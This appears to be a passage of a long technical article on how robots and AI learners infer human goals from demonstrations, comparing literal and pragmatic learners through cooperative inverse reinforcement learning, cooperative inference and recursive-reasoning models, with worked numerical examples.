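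1/2 × (3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × −1.609) + 1/2 × −0.223 = −0.313.

The same calculation gives the other scores. The last column converts each average back into a probability.

| Walker | Learner | Average score | Equivalent probability of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | −0.313 | 73% |
| Pedagogic | Literal | −0.340 | 71% |
| Literal | Literal | −0.477 | 62% |
| Literal | Pragmatic | −0.514 | 60% |

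The theorem predicts this order. Misreading a literal walker lowers the learner's score by 0.037, and misreading a pedagogic one lowers it by 0.027. Even the worst pairing scores higher than −0.693, the score of a learner who saw no walk.

These losses depend on how the learner is scored. If the learner only had to guess the rule, both learners would guess "forbidden" after a walk on the pavement and "allowed" after a walk on the grass. Both would be right 87.5 percent of the time with a teacher and 75 percent with a literal walker, so mistaking one for the other would not lower the learner's accuracy. The ranking allows for such ties.

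At the other extreme, a pragmatic learner may expect teachers always to walk on allowed grass. The first time a literal walker avoids allowed grass, this learner gives the truth a probability of zero and scores minus infinity. A literal learner who misreads a teacher who always walks on allowed grass loses only 0.203.

### What a designer can choose

The two mismatched pairings differ in both the learner and the demonstrator. In the park, the literal learner with a teacher scores 0.174 more than the pragmatic learner with a literal walker. Teaching accounts for 0.137 of this difference, since it raises even a literal learner's score from −0.477 to −0.340. Only the remaining 0.037 comes from the literal learner doing better than the pragmatic one when both watch a literal walker. A designer can choose the learner but usually not the people it will watch, so it is more useful to compare two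 learners watching the same people.

The theorem doesn't settle that comparison. These payoffs also satisfy the ranking:

| | Pedagogic demonstrator | Literal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic learner | 1 | 0.4 |
| Literal learner | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Here it costs 0.5 to misread a teacher but only 0.05 to misread someone who is simply acting. If p is the probability that the demonstrator is teaching, the pragmatic learner has the better average when

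0.5 × p > 0.05 × (1 − p),

which is true whenever p is greater than 1/11. If half of the demonstrators teach, the pragmatic learner averages 0.70 and the literal learner 0.475. In the park, the costs are closer together and the pragmatic learner comes out ahead only if more than about 57 percent of walkers teach.

The theorem does imply that the literal learner has the better worst case. It does worst with a literal demonstrator, and no other learner can do better with that demonstrator. A designer who wants the highest guaranteed payoff should choose the literal learner. In the table, this raises the guarantee from 0.4 to 0.45 but halves the payoff whenever the person is teaching. The pragmatic learner is the better choice for a designer who wants to minimize the loss from a wrong assumption, since that loss is at most 0.05.

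The designer can also build a learner that treats stance as unknown. In the park, a learner that assigns equal probability to the two stances scores −0.322 with a teacher and −0.484 with a literal walker. Both scores are less than 0.01 below those of a learner given the walker's stance. Its worst score is slightly lower than the literal learner's worst, −0.477, but its average is better than that of either fixed assumption if half of the walkers teach.

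All of this assumes that people who try to teach help a literal learner. Suppose a walker wrongly thinks the learner already knows about the grass, and wants to show that the pavement is allowed too. The walker therefore takes the pavement three times in four where both are allowed. The literal learner then scores −0.615, which is worse than if the walker hadn't tried to teach. The theorem doesn't cover this walker. It also assumes that the pragmatic learner knows how teachers behave, which is demanding with real people.

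### When the robot is there to help

Researchers who favor pragmatic learners argue that a person who knows a robot is trying to help has a reason to teach it, and that a good robot should expect to be taught.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the main formal version of this argument. It describes two problems with using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to make robots helpful. First, a robot that watches people make coffee and adopts the reward it infers might want coffee for itself. Second, someone who is only making coffee has no reason to show the robot where the spare supplies are or what to do if the pot is left on the hot plate.

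Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the person and the robot as partners in a common-payoff game, also called an assistance game. Only the person knows the reward function. Both know the initial probability of each possible reward function, see each other's actions, and receive the person's reward. Even with no separate bonus for teaching, the person teaches because a better-informed robot will earn more of the reward they share. The robot learns for the same reason.

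Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ points to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot isn't told θ and initially treats all values as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02 points, and the robot would then make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each item, the pair is worth 1 point, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. The person loses 0.02 points on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The person does best to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would do so only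 if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach, even if the robot assumes that they won't. This is a good argument that people have reason to teach, but it doesn't establish that the robot has to expect teaching. In the office example, a literal robot and a pragmatic robot would make the same items after each of the person's three possible choices, so the whole gain comes from what the person chooses.

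Their simulations also used a literal robot. A simulated person guided it around a grid, either collecting as much reward as possible or taking a route designed to teach. In one example, the reward-collecting route went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching route visited both good areas. The robot then acted alone on what it had inferred. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot inferred rewards more accurately and behaved better after the teaching routes. This supports the middle inequality in the ranking, that a literal learner benefits from being taught.

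### Robots that expect to be taught

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that expects teaching. The person is noisily rational, which means they are more likely to choose an action the better the team will do after the robot sees it. The robot interprets the action knowing that the person chose it this way. The two strategies form an equilibrium, meaning each is suited to the other.

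In their example, a person wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot sees the same actions but doesn't work out the right recipe. Unlike in the office example, whether the robot gets it right here depends on how it interprets the person's actions.

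With four possible recipes and a fairly rational person (β = 5), a pragmatic robot and a pedagogic person made the right meal 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for a literal robot and a literal person. With a very erratic person (β = 1), the figures were 29 and 24 percent. Both the person and the robot differ between the two pairs, so these results don't show what happens when a robot wrongly assumes the person is teaching.

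Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) also simulated the mismatched pairings in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a similar cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes. The table shows how often each pairing made the right recipe when the person was noisily rational and the robot expected this.

| Simulated person | Robot expects teaching | Robot expects no teaching |
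|---|---|---|
| Teaches | 97% | 75% |
| Only cooks | 41% | 48% |

The four results fall in the theorem's order, but the pragmatic robot would still have the better average if more than about 26 percent of people taught. A robot loses about 7 percentage points when it wrongly expects teaching and about 22 when it fails to expect it.

The advantage disappeared when the simulated people were perfectly rational and the robots expected them to be. Both robots then always succeeded with a teacher. With someone who only cooked, the robot that expected teaching succeeded 74 percent of the time and the other robot 70 percent. This small reversal of the theorem's order is probably random variation, since a true best response can't do worse. In both versions, whether the person taught mattered more than what the robot expected. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot with 12 people, in which the robot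 that expected teaching was clearly more successful only in the hardest version of the game.

### Agreeing on what a signal means

These results rely on the person and the robot using compatible strategies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of strategies as if the two could coordinate perfectly before the game, but acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow a strategy. Fisac and colleagues add that there may be more than one equilibrium. For example, a person could press a blue button to ask for a blue object and a red button to ask for a red one, but the opposite code would work just as well if both used it. People usually settle on the more obvious code, and a robot would need to do the same.

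*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives the person and the assistant separate learning algorithms that let them reach good strategies through repeated interaction, without agreeing on them in advance. However, real people may not learn the way their algorithm prescribes.

Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, prove that inferences between a cooperating teacher and learner remain stable under small differences in their beliefs. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) similarly finds that such communication is robust when the two sides don't share all of their assumptions. These results make pragmatic learning look less fragile, but they concern people who are trying to communicate, so they don't cover a learner who mistakes simple acting for teaching.

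### Whether the person can correct the robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond directly to Milli and Dragan, arguing that a pragmatic robot gives people more control because it reacts more strongly to what they do, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

In the block-stacking game, two blocks are already in place, and the person and then the robot each add one more. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the other, an L, needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants the L can start with either block, so a first block at the side fits either shape.

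Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 1/4 to the person wanting both blocks at the side. If the person puts a block there, a literal robot's probability rises to at most 2/5, so it still puts the last block on top and completes the L. If the person puts a block on top, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also completes the L. A person who wants both blocks at the side therefore can't get that shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that the person can't correct it in time. A pragmatic robot interprets a block at the side as a sign that the person wants both there, and a block on top as a sign that they want the L, so a person who knows this can get either shape.

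This helps people who know how the robot will interpret their actions, but other people can lose control over what it builds. Someone who wants the L and isn't thinking about the robot will start at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wrong shape. If a quarter of people want both blocks at the side, as the robot expects, the literal robot builds the right shape 75 percent of the time, whether or not the person is teaching. The pragmatic robot always succeeds with teachers but only 62.5 percent of the time with people who are simply acting, so it does better on average if more than a third of people teach.

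The comparison changes if people very rarely want one of the shapes. If only 1 percent of people want both blocks at the side, the literal robot is right 99 percent of the time. The pragmatic robot is right only 50.5 percent of the time with people who are simply acting, so about 98 percent of people would have to teach for it to do better on average. A designer might still prefer the pragmatic robot if people who want the unusual shape have no other way to stop a harmful mistake. But a robot that asked people which shape they wanted, when it could, would avoid both robots' mistakes.

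### Making the learner easier to teach

Milli and Dragan agree that teaching is valuable, but propose helping people to teach instead of making robots expect it. They suggest that simpler robots might be better if people find them easier to teach. In the ranking, this means moving from a literal demonstrator to a pedagogic one while keeping the learner literal. In the park, that change adds 0.137, and then replacing the literal learner with a pragmatic one adds only 0.027 more. In the cooking simulation by Malik and colleagues, the two steps are closer, adding about 27 and 22 percentage points.

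Another advantage of the proposal, which these numbers don't reflect, is that a literal learner makes the right assumption if the person doesn't teach. But a person can teach it well only if they can predict what it will infer. Milli and Dragan offer the idea as a direction for research and don't test whether people find simpler robots easier to teach.

The 2016 simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a literal learner is easiest to teach when it expects an intermediate level of rationality from the person. A learner that expects random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration. One that expects perfect behavior may predict the same route from many reward functions, which leaves the person no way to show which of them is right. A learner that allows for some imperfection gives the person more routes with distinct meanings.

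Training can also help a learner interpret demonstrations better without making it assume that someone is teaching. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained simulated robot arms to stack blocks in 35 arrangements. Some learners earned an extra reward when they could infer their own goal from their own movements. With 100 demonstrations per goal, this training raised learners' accuracy at inferring the teacher's goals from 50 to 69 percent when the teacher made its goals clear, and from 31 to 61 percent when the teacher only did the task.

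Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call these learners pragmatic, but the learners have no model of the teacher and don't interpret its actions as lessons, so their improvement with teachers that only did the task doesn't contradict the theorem. The improvement shows that a designer can sometimes gain more by improving how a learner interprets every demonstrator than by choosing which kind to expect.

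## What happens with real demonstrators and learners

A pragmatic learner relies on a model of how teachers behave, but real teachers may not follow it. Researchers have used the routes that people took through the color game to test how much this matters.

### Whether real teaching helps a literal learner

In 2016, Ho and colleagues gave these routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, a literal learner. The program searches for the tile values that would make a route most probable, and it can also settle on values between those in the game's eight reward functions. Its estimates were closer to the truth when it learned from people who were showing than from people who were doing, so real teaching helped a literal learner, as the theorem assumes.

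However, Ho and colleagues let the program give a positive value only to the goal tile, so it couldn't interpret a teacher's loops as a liking for colored tiles. The test therefore doesn't show how well a literal learner would learn from teachers if it could infer such preferences.

### Literal and pragmatic learners on the same routes

Milli and Dragan used the same routes to compare a literal learner with a pragmatic one. At the end of a route, each learner guesses the reward function to which it assigns the highest probability. The guess is correct only if it gets all three colors right, so random guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time.

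| Accuracy | Order in the theorem | Order with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Pedagogic demonstrator, pragmatic learner | Showing, literal learner |
| Second | Pedagogic demonstrator, literal learner | Showing, pragmatic learner |
| Third | Literal demonstrator, literal learner | Doing, literal learner |
| Lowest | Literal demonstrator, pragmatic learner | Doing, pragmatic learner |

As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner was significantly less accurate with people who were doing the task than the literal learner was with people who were showing it. The two most accurate pairings were both with people who were showing the task, but the literal learner had a higher average accuracy than the pragmatic learner, which expects teaching. That difference wasn't statistically significant and may be due to chance. Still, expecting teaching brought no detectable benefit with real teachers,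 although it did with simulated ones.

This matters to a designer deciding whether enough people teach to justify a pragmatic learner. In the park, a pragmatic learner was justified if more than about 57 percent of walkers taught, but only because it gained something from those who did. If a pragmatic learner gains nothing from teachers and loses accuracy with everyone else, no share of teachers can justify it. Milli (2022) concludes in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* that the robot should be literal even if the person is not. The averages support this, but half of the case rests on a nonsignificant difference in a single game.

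### People who were asked to teach

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the showing group hadn't been teaching. To check, they compared how well the literal and pedagogic models fitted each person's routes. The literal model fitted better for 89.7 percent of the people told to do the task, but the pedagogic model fitted better for only 70.0 percent of those told to show it.

These figures also indicate that if the two groups were the same size, a program that chose the better-fitting model would correctly identify a person's group about 80 percent of the time. People who watched silent clips of everyday tasks were right 52.5 to 61 percent of the time. But the program had an easier job, because it could use a person's routes from all the rounds and the correct reward function for each. A learner that also had to work out which colors were safe would probably do worse.

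Some of the remaining 30 percent of the showing group may have been teaching, but in a way that the pedagogic model doesn't describe. Milli and Dragan nevertheless simulated a group in which 70 percent of demonstrators followed the pedagogic model and the rest were literal. The pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, while the literal learner's hardly changed. This implies that the pragmatic learner was right only about two-thirds of the time with the simulated literal demonstrators, since 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 67 is about 90.

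They also tried the action mixture, in which α is the probability of teaching at each step. The best single value of α for the showing group was 0.5, but even values of 0.01 and 0.99 fitted far better than 0 or 1.

A few very unlikely steps could explain this. Suppose the literal model gives one step of a 20-step route a probability of one in a million, while the pedagogic model gives it 1/2. With α at 0.01, that step's probability rises to about 1/200, 5,000 times as high. The probability of each of the other 19 steps falls by at most 1 percent, so the whole route becomes at least 4,000 times as probable. A mixture can therefore fit well just because it avoids near-zero probabilities. This makes an α of 0.5 weak evidence that people spent half their time teaching.

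The best value of α also varied widely between people, and the estimates tended to form two clusters. The pragmatic learner was 97 percent accurate when every simulated demonstrator had an α of 0.5, but its accuracy fell to 90 percent when the demonstrators had the values estimated for real individuals. Someone who teaches on half of their steps will probably take several informative ones, but someone who almost never teaches may take none, and the pragmatic learner will then infer too much from their route.

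Neither simulation explains the result with real people. At 90 percent, the pragmatic learner would still have been more accurate than the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that real teachers must also depart from the model in ways not yet identified, and that the literal learner is more robust to those departures.

One possible reason, which they don't test, is that the literal learner expects more noise. Milli and Dragan took their settings from the 2018 paper by Ho and colleagues, who chose them because the simulated routes looked like real ones. There, the literal learner assumes a β of about 0.33, while the pragmatic learner assumes that teachers have a β of 1. If one step is two points worse than another, the literal learner rates it about half as likely and the pragmatic learner about one seventh as likely. A single odd step can therefore mislead the pragmatic learner more. If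 Milli and Dragan kept both settings, some of the literal learner's robustness may come from expecting noise rather than from expecting people to be simply acting. Varying the two assumptions separately would show which one matters.

### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic learner by giving it the mixture model, which describes people more accurately, but the learner did no better on the routes of people who were showing. They explain that a model can get worse at inferring what people want even as it gets better at predicting what they do.

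They measure the two abilities separately. Predictive likelihood is the probability that a model gives to people's actions when it has their true rewards. Inferential likelihood is the probability that it gives to their true rewards after seeing their actions:

predictive likelihood = product over people of P(action | true reward)

inferential likelihood = product over people of P(true reward | action)

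Their proof uses nine observations, which we can think of as nine people who each take one of three routes. Three people have reward A and six have reward B. Both models start with even odds between the two rewards and make the same predictions for A but different predictions for B.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with reward A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with reward B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
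| Both models' probabilities for A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Accurate model's probabilities for B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Skewed model's probabilities for B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The accurate model matches the observed frequencies exactly, and its predictive likelihood is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033. The skewed model reverses the probabilities of the middle and right routes for B, which gives (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008. The observed routes are therefore four times as likely under the accurate model.

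To compare the inferences, we need only look at the three people who took the middle route, because the left route proves A and the right route proves B in both models. After seeing the middle route, the accurate model gives each reward a probability of 1/2, so its inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. The skewed model gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3. One of the three people has reward A and two have reward B, so its inferential likelihood is

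(1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148.

The skewed model makes worse predictions but better inferences. Milli and Dragan's claim holds with the correct exponent, but they print the exponent in this last formula as 3, which would give about 0.099 and reverse the comparison.

The skewed model does better only because its error compensates for a wrong starting assumption. Both models start with equal probabilities for the two rewards, although twice as many people have reward B as reward A. If they started with probabilities of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, the accurate model would score 0.148 and the skewed one 0.128. A wrong starting assumption can't explain what went wrong in the color game, because every participant played one round with each reward function, so equal starting probabilities were correct.

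A model can also predict better and infer worse when the starting probabilities are right. Suppose half of the parks allow walking on the grass, every walker is literal, and people on the pavement keep left 90 percent of the time, whatever the rule about the grass. One learner's model includes this habit but wrongly assumes that everyone is teaching. Another's correctly assumes that everyone is literal but treats both sides of the pavement as equally likely.

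The model that includes the habit predicts walks better, assigning a typical one about 23 percent more probability. But the side of the pavement a person walks on is unrelated to the rule about the grass, so a learner with this model infers the rule no better than any other pragmatic learner. On the logarithmic score used earlier for the park, it averages −0.514, compared with −0.477 for the learner that doesn't know about the habit. Similarly, a mixture model may fit people's routes better because of details unrelated to which colors are safe.

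### Learning to infer rewards from examples

Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models for how well they infer rewards instead of how well they predict actions. They warn that this is harder to compute, because each inference compares the true reward with every other candidate. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by not modeling the demonstrator. They collect behavior from tasks whose rewards they already know, then train a neural network to infer the rewards from the behavior. One part of the network summarizes the demonstrations, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in any given situation. Training reduces the squared error of these predictions.

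Suppose such a network learned from the 400 imaginary parks in which half of the walkers teach. Of the 275 walkers who took the pavement, 200 were in parks that forbid walking on the grass. If forbidden grass is worth −2 points and allowed grass 0, the network would learn to predict that the grass is worth −2 × 200/275, or about −1.45, after one walk on the pavement. A learner that treats stance as unknown would calculate the same average, but the network would produce it without any concept of teaching.

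Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, this method leads to the best decisions the behavior allows. The proof assumes that people behave the same way after training as they did during it. If half the walkers taught during training but none do afterward, the network will still predict −1.45 instead of the correct −1.33. The designer no longer has to specify how often people teach, but the training examples still have to contain the right share of teachers.

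The experiments used a simulated robot arm. In one, the arm demonstrated each task with a gesture, reaching toward the place where an object belonged without picking the object up. After learning from 1,280 tasks with known rewards, the network inferred rewards for new tasks from such gestures. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for a robot trained on the true rewards. Robots trained with any of three standard imitation methods ended no closer to the goal than they started.

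The network also learned from demonstrations that were consistently aimed at the wrong place, because it could learn to correct a consistent error. It did less well when the movements were very noisy.

These results are promising for teaching, since a gesture conveys a goal without achieving it. But a script produced every demonstration, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people who teach in different ways or don't teach at all. The method can also need a lot of data. In a harder version of the object-moving task, robots closed 78 percent of the distance when the network learned from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 known rewards each, but only 2 percent when it learned from 80 tasks with 100 each.

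### People as learners

People have far more experience than any of these programs of watching others, so they may be better at allowing for the difference between doing and showing. In Experiment 1b of *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues showed new participants the 464 routes from the color game. Each observer watched one route, judged whether each of the three colors was safe or dangerous, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They gained five cents for each right answer and lost five for each wrong one.

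The experimenters told half of the observers that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colors were safe. They told the other half nothing about the demonstrator's intention. Two people saw each route with each instruction, for a total of 1,856 observers.

| Comparison | Odds of a correct judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Route from someone showing instead of doing | 1.5 times as high | 3.3 points higher |
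| Told that the demonstrator was showing instead of told nothing | 1.14 times as high | 3.6 points higher |

With these odds, an observer who would otherwise be right 75 percent of the time would be right 82 percent of the time with a showing route and 77 percent with the instruction. The instruction's effect on accuracy was only just statistically significant. The demonstrator's behavior therefore mattered more than the observer's expectations, which supports Milli and Dragan's suggestion of helping people to teach. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) includes a user study of how 26 people's teaching changes when a robot guides it. The study measures how long they spend on demonstrations, how often their attempts fail, and whether what they learn about teaching carries over to a similar task.

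The instruction appeared to help people. But when Milli and Dragan ran their learners on the same routes, they found no benefit from assuming that the demonstrator was teaching. Ho and colleagues also ran literal and pragmatic models on these routes and report that the results resembled the human judgments. The scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Ho and colleagues scored the probability that a model gave to each color's true value, while Milli and Dragan gave credit only when the learner's best guess was right about all three colors. A learner that became slightly more accurate about individual colors could improve on Ho and colleagues' score but not on Milli and Dragan's.

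### Why expecting teaching did no detectable harm

In theory, expecting teaching should help people who see a showing route and hurt those who see a doing route. Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the instruction's effect depended on the kind of route, but their estimate is imprecise. For people who saw doing routes, the reported figures imply that the instruction multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by roughly 1.09, with a plausible range from about 0.9 to 1.3. A small harm, such as a fall from 75 to 73 percent correct, remains possible.

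The observers' task could also have hidden some of the harm. They only had to choose between "safe" and "dangerous", so the instruction could have made them too sure of their answers without changing which colors they called safe. The confidence ratings fit this explanation, since the instruction raised confidence by roughly three points even for doing routes, which nobody had intended as lessons. Overall, the instruction raised confidence about as much as a showing route did, but improved accuracy much less.

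People may also have been more flexible than the pragmatic learner. An observer who expected teaching but saw the demonstrator go straight to the goal could have decided that the demonstrator wasn't trying to teach. The instruction may also have made people watch more carefully, which would help with either kind of route.

Finally, the observers who were told nothing weren't necessarily literal learners. They knew they were watching a demonstration by a partner, and some may have assumed the partner was trying to help. The experiment therefore compared people told to expect teaching with people who may have half expected it already. Telling a third group that the demonstrator didn't know anyone was watching would more clearly test what happens when people mistake simple acting for teaching.

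## When teacher and learner reason to different depths

A teacher can plan for a literal learner, and a learner can expect such a teacher. Both can then reason further: the teacher might realize that the learner expects to be taught, the learner might realize that the teacher knows this, and so on. A person's recursion depth is the number of rounds of this "I think that you think" reasoning they do. A learner who correctly believes that someone is teaching can still misread the lesson if teacher and learner stop at different depths.

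### The ladder in the park

The literal walker has depth 0. At each depth, the learner assumes the walker has the same depth. The walker at the next depth chooses each route with a probability proportional to how strongly that learner would believe the truth after seeing that route. The pedagogic walker and the pragmatic learner therefore have depth 1. Milli and Dragan describe the same recursion but use only depths 0 and 1.

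The pragmatic learner gives "allowed" a probability of 1 after a walk on the grass and 1/5 after a walk on the pavement. The ratio is 5 to 1, so a walker at depth 2 walks on the grass five times in six when it is allowed. About 17 of the 100 walkers in parks that allow walking on the grass therefore take the pavement, as do all 100 in parks that forbid it. A learner who expects this gives "allowed" a probability of 1/7 after a walk on the pavement.

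| Depth | Walker takes the pavement where grass is allowed | Learner's probability of "allowed" after a walk on the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/9 |
| k | 1/(2k + 2) | 1/(2k + 3) |

The pattern continues because a learner who gives "allowed" a probability of 1/(2k + 3) leads the next walker to take the pavement with a probability of 1/(2k + 4), and Bayes' rule then gives the next learner a probability of 1/(2k + 5) for "allowed". The learner at depth k considers "forbidden" 2k + 2 times as likely as "allowed", so each round adds 2 to the odds of "forbidden".

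If a learner at depth k watches a walker at depth j, the learner's odds of "forbidden" are (k + 1)/(j + 1) times what they should be. A learner at depth 2 who watches a literal walker (depth 0) is overconfident by a factor of 3, and gives "allowed" a probability of 14 percent instead of 33. A literal learner who watches a walker at depth 2 is underconfident by the same factor. A gap of one level matters less at greater depths, since the factor is 2 between depths 0 and 1 but only 1.5 between depths 1 and 2.

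The next table shows the cost on the logarithmic score used earlier, compared with a learner at the walker's own depth.

| Walker's depth | Literal learner | Learner at depth 1 | Learner at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.037 | 0.086 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.006 | 0 |

A learner can lose far more by reasoning too deeply than by reasoning too shallowly. When the walker is literal, a learner at depth 6 or beyond scores worse than one who saw no walk, and the loss keeps growing with the learner's depth. A literal learner never loses more than 0.203, however deeply the walker reasons.

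These extremes depend on how the walker chooses. If the walker instead receives the 1.65-point bonus for a full unit of the learner's belief, with β = 1, the learner's probability of "allowed" falls from 0.33 to 0.20 and then to 0.17, where it stays. The learner never becomes certain because it knows that a teacher who cares only moderately about being understood will sometimes take the pavement anyway.

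### Recursion without end

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, study what happens when neither side stops. They describe the teacher and learner with two equations:

P_learner(rule | walk) is proportional to P_teacher(walk | rule) × P(rule)

P_teacher(walk | rule) is proportional to P_learner(rule | walk) × P(walk)

Here P(walk) is the teacher's initial leaning toward each walk. Each equation needs the answer to the other, so Yang and colleagues start from a guess and apply the two in turn. If nobody starts out favoring any rule or walk, this amounts to rescaling a table again and again. In the park, the table starts with a 1 for every walk that is possible under a rule:

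| | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 1 | 1 |
| Grass | 1 | 0 |

Dividing each column by its total gives a walker's probabilities, and dividing each row by its total gives a learner's. If we start with the columns, the top left number becomes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, alternating between the ladder's walkers and learners. An example by Yang and colleagues has the same shape but starts with the rows. Their first learner only rules out what is impossible, so it gives "allowed" a probability of 1/2 after a walk on the pavement. The next two learners give it 1/4 and 1/6.

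In both versions, the numbers approach a perfect code in which grass always means "allowed" and the pavement always means "forbidden". Yang and colleagues measure progress by the average probability the learner assigns to the truth. When walker and learner reason to the same depth, this probability is 67 percent at depth 0, 80 percent at depth 1 and 86 percent at depth 2, but it doesn't reach 99 percent until depth 49.

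Only some tables lead to a perfect code. Suppose we pair every walk with a different rule. In the park, there are two possible sets of pairs: pavement with "forbidden" and grass with "allowed", or the reverse. The reverse includes a walk on forbidden grass, which has a 0 in the table. Yang and colleagues prove that a square table settles to a limit if at least one set of pairs has no zeros, and that communication becomes perfect only if there is exactly one such set. Wang and colleagues extend the proof of a limit to tables of any shape, provided no row or column is empty.

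If walkers sometimes cross forbidden grass, neither set of pairs contains a zero, and the code stays imperfect. We can find the limit without computing each round, because rescaling never changes the ratio between the products of the two sets. For the walker with β = 1 and a two-point penalty for forbidden grass, this ratio is e², or about 7.4. The learner's odds of "forbidden" after a walk on the pavement approach its square root, about 2.7 to 1. With walkers this erratic, even endless recursion only lowers the probability of "allowed" to 0.27, from 0.36 for the literal learner.

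### What the robustness results cover

Wang and colleagues show that some numbers in the starting table don't affect the limit. In the original park, where nobody crosses forbidden grass, one such number is how often a literal walker takes the pavement when the grass is allowed. Endless recursion leads to the same code whether that number is 10 percent or 90 percent, so the teacher and learner don't need to agree on it.

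Errors in other numbers can change the limit. Wang and colleagues prove that this change shrinks to zero as the error does, but it can be much larger than the error. If one walker in 10,000 slips and crosses forbidden grass, the learner's final probability of "allowed" after a walk on the pavement rises from 0 to about 1 percent, a hundred times the change in the table.

*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* tests larger disagreements by simulation. In 100-by-100 tables, the researchers raised 3 percent of one side's numbers by as much as the largest number in the table. Full recursion preserved more of the communication than a single step did, but it became less robust when teachers strongly favored the most informative choice, because this exaggerates small disagreements. In the extreme case, two people who disagree about which overall code is best can end up with completely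 different codes.

*Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) extends the theory to several lessons, with both sides recalculating the table after each one.

The discussion so far concerns people who carry out the same procedure from slightly different starting points. A learner who recurses without end and a walker who stops at depth 0 differ by more than that. When the walker stays on the pavement, the learner becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, and is wrong one time in three.

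### How deeply people reason

Behavioral economists have studied depth of reasoning in games where the best choice depends on what others choose. In one such game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects random picks, which average 50, chooses about 33, while someone who expects others to choose 33 chooses 22. In a level-k model, each player responds to players exactly one level below, rather than to a mixture of all the lower levels as in the cognitive hierarchy model that Camerer, Ho and Chong introduced in 2004.

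Players who reason deeply act less extremely when they allow for learners who reason to different depths. If a walker at depth 2 thinks the learner is equally likely to be literal or pragmatic, the walker expects the learner, on average, to assign a probability of 4/15 to "allowed" after seeing a walk on the pavement. The walker therefore walks on the grass, when it is allowed, 79 percent of the time instead of 83 percent. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2004 paper among studies suggesting that people usually reason no more than two levels deep.

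Frank and Goodman introduced the rational speech act model in 2012, which applies a short version of the same recursion to language. A literal listener gives equal probability to everything a message could truthfully describe. A speaker chooses each message with probability proportional to that listener's belief in the right answer after hearing it, raised to a power λ. A higher λ means the speaker more strongly prefers informative messages. A pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice. At λ = 1, the speaker follows the same rule as the walkers on the ladder.

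In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) tested whether everyone reasons to the depth that this model assumes. Participants saw three cartoon figures and a message that had supposedly come from an earlier participant, then clicked on the figure they thought the sender meant. The only possible messages were "green monster", "purple monster", "red hat" and "blue hat".

In a simple trial, for example, the message was "red hat", and both a robot and a green monster wore red hats. A sender who meant the monster could have chosen "green monster", but no message described the robot better than "red hat", so the robot is the better guess. This trial has the same structure as the park, with "red hat" corresponding to the pavement, "green monster" to the grass, and the robot to a park that forbids walking on the grass.

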